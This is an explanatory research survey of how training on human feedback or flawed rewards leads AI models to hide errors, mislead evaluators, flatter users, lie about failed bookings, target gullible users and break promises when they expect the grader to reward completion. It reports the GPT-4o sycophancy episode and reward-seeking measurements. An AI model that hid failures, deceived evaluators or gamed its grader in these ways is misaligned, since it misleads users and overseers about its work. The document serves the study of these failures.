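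The main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Suppose π* is truly optimal but does not maximise apparent return, while π_obs maximises apparent return but is not truly optimal. Then, compared with π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

This follows from the definitions. For any policy,

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger for π_obs. This requires a larger Ē⁺, a smaller Ē⁻, or both. A larger Ē⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller Ē⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification.

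Hiding evidence can raise the average apparent return above the average true return only when the evaluator doesn't fully allow for the hiding. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the learner's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, the two averages would be equal, even if the evaluator saw nothing at all. They consider this case unrealistic.

### Hiding a failed installation

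In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the evaluator would dislike it.

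If only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. Suppose that r = 1, p_H = 0.5 and CUDA installs half the time. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Both leave the same log, so the evaluator values both at the average, −2.

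| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator would be better off with a policy that leaves errors visible, but RLHF selects the one that hides them. The evaluator overestimates the selected policy by 1.5 on average, compared with 0 for the best policy, so the selected policy shows deceptive inflation.

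A more suspicious evaluator removes this incentive. In the example, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once p_H is above 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 when r = 1. But suspicion can cause the other failure, overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and that p_H is 0.9. Stopping is now the best policy and still has a return of 1, but the evaluator estimates its return at −4.4 because it suspects a hidden failure. Trying CUDA with errors visible has a return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. The evaluator's estimate for trying it with errors hidden is −2.86. RLHF therefore selects the visible attempt, which will probably fail, because it shows that the agent has hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues also trained learners on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the learners chose these same two policies.

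In the interview, Filan suggests that overjustification may have an advantage, since someone designing the next generation of agents might want to be well informed about what the current ones do. That seems right when the information is worth more than the lost work. The definition of overjustification covers only policies that are worse on balance by the evaluator's standards, but those standards may leave out what the designer learns for later systems.

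### What feedback leaves undetermined

A designer might try to solve the problem by working out what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, and interpreting the feedback accordingly. Lang and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of these beliefs may not reveal what the evaluator wants. Let B turn the returns of runs into the apparent returns of observations, and let Γ turn the rewards for individual states into the returns of runs. A different return function G̃ fits all the feedback if and only if

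G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant and G′ is a change in the returns. G′ must be in the image of Γ, meaning that some assignment of rewards to states produces it. It must also be in the kernel of B, meaning that its average under the evaluator's beliefs is zero for every possible observation.

In the installation example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks each is equally likely. The true reward for success is 10 in both cases. Rewards of 0 with errors visible and 20 with errors suppressed have the same average, so an evaluator with those preferences would make the same choices. But if half of the installations succeed, a learner trained on these rewards would expect an average return of 8 from suppressing errors and −1.5 from leaving them visible. It would suppress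 errors, and further comparisons of the same kind couldn't correct it.

The ambiguity depends on which runs look alike. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, a mathematics library, which normally produces no message when the installation succeeds. The evaluator can't distinguish a silent success from no attempt, but the feedback on other runs is enough to determine the returns of both. The CUDA example lacks this additional evidence. A designer who learns the evaluator's beliefs can therefore correct for them in some cases, but may need to show the evaluator more in others.

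### Training for human approval

The theory describes the policy that RLHF would select with unlimited data. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested an ordinary training process with real people. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

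For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments and the other trained on users' general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

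Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
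|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the tasks that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them. With the specific reward, readers choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

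Programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model than on each from the original, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the programmers relied more on their tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a programmer wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. When answering questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

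When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This supports their view that the flawed reward was responsible. The evaluators' time limits also matter, since the reference answers for the reading questions came from people who had no time limit.

It is unclear whether the models had any internal signal that their outputs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tested the RLHF-trained programming model with a probe from earlier work. The probe had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code under certain conditions, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no such signal, or it may have had one that this probe couldn't detect.

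### Training on user feedback

Users often have more at stake in a conversation than paid evaluators do, and they reveal more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model held new conversations with these simulated users in each round of training. The starting model had already been through safety training and seldom behaved badly in most of the settings.

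In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it raised doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, the assistant learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

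A third setting resembled therapy, with users who wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues had only some users reward this support, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed little change, because the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users.

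Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant no longer learned to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking. Ngo and colleagues had warned that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors notice can favour misbehaviour they miss.

These results show what training can do if some users give exploitable feedback, but they don't measure how many real users give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic because its users had good experiences after taking harmful advice. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also old by now.

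They observed that when the model trained in the therapy setting wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even if it had to misread the situation to do so. In later experiments on motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll (2025) found the same tendency to justify rewarded behaviour in settings that didn't depend on user feedback. *AI Deception*, a broader survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), concludes that it is hard to detect or remove deception with existing alignment methods, including RLHF, because models may learn to appear aligned instead of being aligned.

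### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A problem with user feedback became public after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

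The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that the model's memory of earlier conversations may have contributed in some cases. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that isolated the ratings, its account supports the claim that user feedback contributed but doesn't show how much.

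OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who asks about a business plan may rate the answer within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the plan was any good. Some researchers therefore propose collecting feedback after the consequences are known.

Like the people whose ratings helped to train the model, OpenAI judged it from incomplete observations when it decided to release the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its checks before release. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, which resembled the ratings used in training,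 and later called this the wrong decision.

Some satisfied users in this case may not have held a false belief. Someone can enjoy praise without believing it, and give it a thumbs-up for that reason. A user is mistaken if, for instance, the model's praise convinces them that a poor business plan is good. The ratings alone don't show which users were mistaken.

### Causing, exploiting and sharing a false belief

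In the earlier example, the reviewer falsely believes the coding agent's report that clearing the cache repaired the program. The agent may have caused this belief deliberately, for example by deleting the log entry about the outage. It may have exploited the reviewer's existing belief that outdated caches cause most failures. Or it may have sincerely held the same false belief.

The agent could write the same report in each case and earn the same approval, but definitions of deception treat the cases differently. Chen and colleagues don't require an intention to deceive, but they require that the system benefits from how the other party acts and that this party's belief differs from the system's own. By their definition, the sincere agent doesn't deceive the reviewer. Lang and colleagues' definition doesn't mention the agent's beliefs, so a sincere error can count as deceptive inflation.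 Emmons says in Filan's interview that they left out the agent's mental processes on purpose. In their view, it is enough that the agent finds by trial and error that worse human beliefs bring more reward.

The experiments include some of these cases. The booking assistant caused a false belief by claiming success when it could see the error message. The model that agreed with users' politics exploited whatever false opinions they already held. Wen and colleagues' models are harder to classify. A model that chose the wrong answer about a passage may have believed that answer and only become better at defending it. The programming model may have learned only a habit of writing code that passes simple tests, without any view of its readers.

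Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or content unfaithful to its sources and, on their account, gains nothing from how people respond. That distinction is hard to maintain when a model is trained on human approval. If the model sincerely invents a statistic and an evaluator approves the answer, the approval strengthens the behaviour just as it would strengthen a lie.

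If training strengthens the thinking that came before the reward, as Turner suggests, the agents could still develop different motivations. An agent that hid the outage might become more inclined to think about what the reviewer can see. An agent that exploited the reviewer's opinion might think more about what reviewers already believe, while a sincere agent might look for cache problems more often. We could tell them apart by changing what each party knows. If the reviewer learns that servers often fail, the exploiting agent will change its explanation to match, but the sincere agent will keep blaming the cache until its rewards fall. If the reviewer also gets a copy of the log that the agent can't edit, the concealing agent must report honestly or find something else to hide. Neither Wen's study nor Williams's made this comparison.

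These motivations also fail to be fitting in different ways. The sincere agent is wrong only about the means, so telling it about the server may be enough to correct it. The other two agents may have no false beliefs. They correctly expect the reviewer to approve, but they are pursuing approval for a repair they never made. Learning more about servers gives them no reason to stop.

The differences may not last, because further training can turn one motivation into another. Suppose the sincere agent learns about the outages but the reviewer still blames caches. Honest reports now earn less approval than false ones, so training pushes the agent towards exploiting the reviewer's mistake. The change can also go the other way. Williams and colleagues speculate that their models had in some way internalised the justifications they used to trick users. If so, a model that began by exploiting users'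 mistakes could come to share them.

When an agent and its reviewer share a false belief, the honest report is also the convincing one, so reward doesn't distinguish between aiming to be honest and aiming to convince. Reward favours aiming to convince only when the agent knows something the reviewer doesn't. Ngo and colleagues' argument therefore becomes stronger as agents come to know more than their reviewers, unless the reviewers also get better ways to check the reports.

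## When the reward encodes a false belief about means and ends

In one variant of the cache case, the designer blames outdated caches for most failures and awards a point for every cache the agent clears. The agent only has to discover that clearing caches earns points, which is true, and it can do so without any theory of why tests fail. The designer wants caches cleared only as a means to working programs, but the reward does not encode that purpose, so the agent can come to pursue clearing caches as an end in itself.

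Designers reward intermediate steps because a learner rewarded only for finishing a long task may rarely finish, and so have little to learn from. In the first edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto warned that a learner rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) quote this warning in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and recall two cases in which designers were right that a step helped, but rewarded it without limit. In a boat-racing game, a learner earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the lap. In the other case, a learner steering a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and it circled the destination without arriving.

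### Conflating reward with value

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a confusion of reward with value. Let r(s) be the reward that a situation s deserves for its own sake, by the designer's standards. Its value V(s) also counts what comes later. It is the total amount by which rewards from s onwards exceed the long-run average, if the learner acts as well as possible. A substitute reward r̂ conflates the two if

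c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. At β = 1, the learner receives value as if it were reward.

Their main example has three states:

| State | True reward | If the learner moves | If the learner stays |
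|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

If ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a learner that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. Each round of 17 steps yields 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which a learner gets by staying at the instrumental goal.

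Now suppose the designer changes only the reward for the instrumental goal, from −1 to x. Staying there earns x per step, and going round earns an average of (x + 20)/17 per step. Staying is better once x is above 1.25, which is one-sixteenth of the reward for the terminal goal. Such a small reward is enough because each visit to the terminal goal is followed by another long wait in the common state.

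Conflation raises x in just this way. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.88, and the instrumental goal has a value of 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76. The instrumental goal is worth almost as much as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Mixing these values into the reward gives the following results:

| β | r̂ at the instrumental goal | r̂ at the terminal goal | Average r̂ from going round | Average r̂ from staying at the instrumental goal | True average for the learner's choice |
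|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The learner switches from the best policy to the worst when β passes about 0.126. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it switches at about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

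They trace this sensitivity to two conditions on the environment. Some states, like the terminal goal, must offer high reward but be impossible to visit often. Others, like the instrumental goal, must have high value and be easy to visit often, but give a true reward well below average. If the learner could remain at the terminal goal, it would do so at every degree of conflation. If it could not remain at the instrumental goal, it would have to move on to the terminal one.

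This failure can occur even when the designer understands the environment perfectly. The values in the example are correct, and the instrumental goal does lead to the terminal goal. The mistake is to reward the learner for being in a promising position, because it can then collect that reward repeatedly without ever using the position to reach the terminal goal.

One remedy is to reward the learner for the advantage of its actions instead of for reaching good states. An action's advantage is the value of taking it minus the value of the best action available. In the example, moving has an advantage of 0 in every state, while staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −2.12, so a learner rewarded by advantage keeps moving. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and others (2024), who note that using advantage as the reward preserves the best policy. But Knox and others also found that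 learners did poorly when the reward only approximated the advantage.

### How people's choices turn means into ends

Designers often learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream but can't tell why from the choice alone. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes it and chose them for her health, the assistant would do better to look for healthier ice cream.

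Researchers usually learn a reward by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. They assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. But a person may prefer a clip of a robot approaching a door because of what lies behind the door. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them by where they lead, unlimited data will produce a reward equal to value plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the learner then settles at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

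Something like this happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained learners on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the learner stayed there indefinitely. Both conditions hold, since the learner can stand on the ladder for any length of time but can complete the level only once.

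Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI trained on therapists' choices might learn to treat short periods of resistance as rewarding in themselves. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI could keep prescribing one-minute exercises forever. The belief behind the reward is true here too, since short exercises help patients recover.

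The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Language models that earn reward for individual steps of reasoning can fail in a similar way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores each step. In one response, three steps of preliminary thinking scored well, but some of the six steps that then tried to solve the problem were wrong and scored badly. Adding up the scores in the standard way encouraged the thinking and discouraged the attempt, and the model learned to think without solving anything. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a related failure with a reward that combined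 the average step score, weighted at 40%, with a verdict on the whole solution. The reward and the number of steps both rose during training. In both cases, the model did more of something useful than was helpful, but neither is conflation in the strict sense, because the scores measured whether a step was correct, not how much it contributed to the answer.

### A false belief about the environment

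If a person's picture of the environment is wrong, their choices can also put that mistake into the reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three models of how people score a clip:

- **Partial return** adds up the rewards within the clip.
- **Bootstrapped return** adds the value that the person assigns to the state where the clip ends.
- **Cumulative advantage** adds up the advantages of the actions in the clip, as the person estimates them.

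Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. To put numbers on it, suppose the robot is in cell 2 of a row of seven cells and the treasure is in cell 7. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives +10. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. The left end is a solid wall, but some people believe the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left would appear in cell 7.

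| What the person believes | Partial return, A and B | Bootstrapped return, A and B | Cumulative advantage, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall is solid | −1 and −2 | 3 and 5 | −2 and 0 |
| The row wraps around | −1 and −2 | 8 and 5 | 0 and −3 |

For instance, a person who believes that the row wraps around thinks the robot in cell 1 is one step from the treasure, and so values that cell at 10 − 1 = 9. The bootstrapped return of A is then −1 + 9 = 8. Partial return predicts that everyone will prefer A, because it is shorter. The other two models predict, more plausibly, that people who know about the wall will prefer B.

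Suppose the mistaken person chooses by cumulative advantage and a standard learner treats the scores as rewards. Pushing left in cell 1 gets 0, the highest score any action can have, because the person thinks it leads straight to the treasure. Moving right gets −2, so the robot pushes against the wall forever. If the person had known about the wall, pushing left would have scored −1 and moving right 0, and the robot would have gone to the treasure. So rewarding good moves instead of good positions works only if the person is right about where the moves lead.

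A learner that assumes cumulative advantage does no better. It correctly models the wall as solid and assumes that the person does too, so it can explain the preference for going left only by assigning reward to the left end. Marklund and Van Roy show that the resulting policy would be best if the person's beliefs were true.

Bootstrapped return is the model that separates goals from beliefs. The learner uses the choices to estimate two functions, one for reward and one for the value that the person assigns to each final state. The false belief goes into the second, which the learner can discard. For example, the robot might push against the wall once in one clip and three times in another. Both clips end in cell 1, so the person's mistaken estimate of 9 applies to both. Their bootstrapped returns are 8 and 6, and the person's preference for the first clip shows that each push has a negative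 reward. Under cumulative advantage, both clips score 0 because the person judges each push by what it should achieve rather than by its result in the clip. The choices therefore never reveal the negative reward.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people's comparisons of three-state clips, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the people's estimates of value were larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancel out.

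The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. First, some reward function must represent what the person wants in the long run. Second, the person must judge each clip by imagining how events would continue after it, using the same picture of the environment every time. That picture may be false, but it must be one in which the clip doesn't permanently change how often each state occurs. The learner must also be able to observe the features that the person cares about.

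The most doubtful assumption is that people choose by bootstrapped return. The model also works if they choose by partial return, the special case where every final state has a value of 0. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, all three methods can learn a reward that makes the robot behave wrongly. No method can separate goals from beliefs without some assumption about how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy's experiment used simulated people who chose exactly as the model assumes.

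### Accidental correlates

A learned reward can also be wrong when nobody has a false belief and nobody looks ahead. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons between runs of simulated robots. A formula for the true reward generated the choices, so they contained no human error. The reward models predicted new choices well, but robots trained on them often failed:

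| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, but this difference becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

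Learning the evaluator's beliefs would not have helped in the feeding task, because nobody thought that a spoon belonged behind the head, whereas someone in the grid example did think that the left end was a good place to go. Removing irrelevant information did help the reaching robot, but hiding relevant information made matters worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

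These experiments are old and used simple robots, but the problem persists in language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all favoured answers that agreed with the user, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They showed that, for a simplified class of policies, training gives weight to features that merely accompany good answers. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that this happens even with unlimited data and no mistaken preferences. One such feature is looking successful. During training, the best way to look successful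 is usually to do the task well, but a more capable model with more freedom may find other ways.

### When the means stops working

In the three-state example, suppose the route from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal closes, and moving on now leads only back to the common state. With the true reward, a learner that discovers this stays in the common state and earns 0. With a degree of conflation of 0.10, the reward for the instrumental goal is still 0.78, so the learner goes there and stays, for a true average reward of −1. Before the route closed, the same reward produced the best possible behaviour, so a designer who checked the learner's performance then would have found nothing wrong. The same pattern occurs at any degree of conflation between about 0.056 and 0.126.

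The discovery changes what the learner knows about the route, but it doesn't change the reward. In the cache example, a designer who read the server's log would no longer want to reward clearing caches. The agent can read the same log, accept that the caches were never at fault, and still be motivated to clear them, because each one still earns a point. The agent may have no false belief to correct, but its motivation is unfitting because clearing good caches isn't worth doing. The designer's mistake explains why the agent has that motivation.

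Correcting the designer's belief may not be enough either if training has already made clearing caches an end in itself for the agent. Marklund and colleagues mention a similar explanation of human desires for food and play, which seem to be hardwired even though they contribute only indirectly to genetic fitness. People who learn this don't usually stop wanting to play, and few would say they should.

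A learner could correct itself if it kept the designer's goals separate from the designer's beliefs. Suppose the grid robot has learned from the mistaken person's choices that each step has a reward of -1 and the treasure has a reward of 10, and has stored the high value of cell 1 separately as that person's estimate. When it finds that the wall is solid, it can discard the estimate and turn right. A robot that has learned a single reward from the same choices can't separate the estimate from the goals, so it may keep pushing against the wall even after finding that it is solid.

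## When behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader

The agent that clears caches because it wrongly thinks the grader checks for that command loses no reward for its mistake. A false belief about a grader can also support good conduct. Suppose an agent admits when its repairs fail, because it believes someone compares every report with the log, but nobody actually reads the logs. While the agent stays honest, it won't learn this from its rewards, because it never makes a false claim that would go unpunished.

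If the agent does learn that nobody reads the logs, its behaviour will then depend on why it was honest. An agent that wants the reviewer to know the truth will keep admitting its failures, but one that wants only approval will no longer have a reason to. Until they learn this, both kinds of agent write the same reports and earn the same reward.

Training can also make the agent dishonest without correcting its belief. If the agent falsely claims success once and the reviewer approves, the policy-gradient update makes similar claims more likely, whatever the agent believes about the logs.

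In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite analyses of models' written reasoning that suggest current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. They add that further training typically reduces such errors, but it can do so only on tasks where the error lowers reward.

### Measuring reward-seeking

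Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment. The boat that circled the same targets was not reward-seeking in this sense, since nothing suggests that it represented a grader. A model may represent its grader when it writes code but not when it chats, so any measurement applies only to the kind of task tested.

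A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model openly disregarded the user. But a model may not act on the reasoning it writes, so Højmark and colleagues ask whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed something else about the grader.

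To answer it, they use synthetic document finetuning, which changes what a language model believes by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true. They start with two copies of the same model. One copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then solve the same programming tasks. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

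R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader against the users.

The researchers added the opposing preference because their first approach, changing beliefs about one authority at a time, had failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and they gave it documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too. It can't easily assume this if it believes users want the opposite.

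For the coding styles, each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and news articles. The documents described only what each party preferred. They never showed an AI model acting on a preference, because the copy might have imitated that behaviour.

The claims had to be false because real graders and developers mostly want the same thing, which makes a model that follows one look just like a model that follows the other. If the researchers had put the claims in the prompt, a model would probably not have believed them, since many were implausible, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops. It might also have recognised that it was being tested. In some hand-picked transcripts, one model appeared loyal to users but chose their preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the grader's stated preference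 as a trap.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark's team attributes this to the version rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well of the three. That explanation is plausible, and it shows that training a model to please users may not remove an existing preference for the grader.

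### Keeping or breaking a promise

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average influence of the grader's supposed style preferences grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented law. When the grader was not one of the two authorities, the differences changed comparatively little. This roughly fits Christiano's argument that training favours the pursuit of reward. However, the grader's influence did not increase in every case, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four original sets of tasks.

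Quotation marks and loops have little moral importance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to complete a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

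| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The team used this scale for the coding styles because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points. On either scale, the late checkpoint was about five times as sensitive as the early one. In a second test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences. The difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

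In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that its answers usually earn marks for passing tests. It made the promise, broke it by using the tool, and did not tell the user.

When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke fewer promises than the early one (9% against 24%). Someone who tested the models only under that belief would have concluded that training had made o3 more trustworthy. This copy of the late checkpoint had learned that the developer's leadership preferred finished tasks, so it was not keeping its promises out of obedience to the developer.

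The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed the rate little, while learning that it rewarded honesty coincided with a large drop. But the grader's supposed preference may not explain the whole drop. At the early checkpoint, even the documents in which the grader rewarded completion pushed the rate well below its starting level. Højmark's team suspects that so much text about honesty and promises made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence of the effect of beliefs about the grader than the drop from the starting level.

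The study also doesn't show what happens when a model loses a belief, because the two copies learned opposite things and neither was later corrected. If the researchers are right about the motivation, correcting the belief should end the good behaviour, but a habit of keeping promises might outlast the belief that produced it.

### Other explanations for the results

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The tasks were mostly short, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated an earlier version of the procedure five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within four percentage points of one another, but the five copies shared most of their documents.

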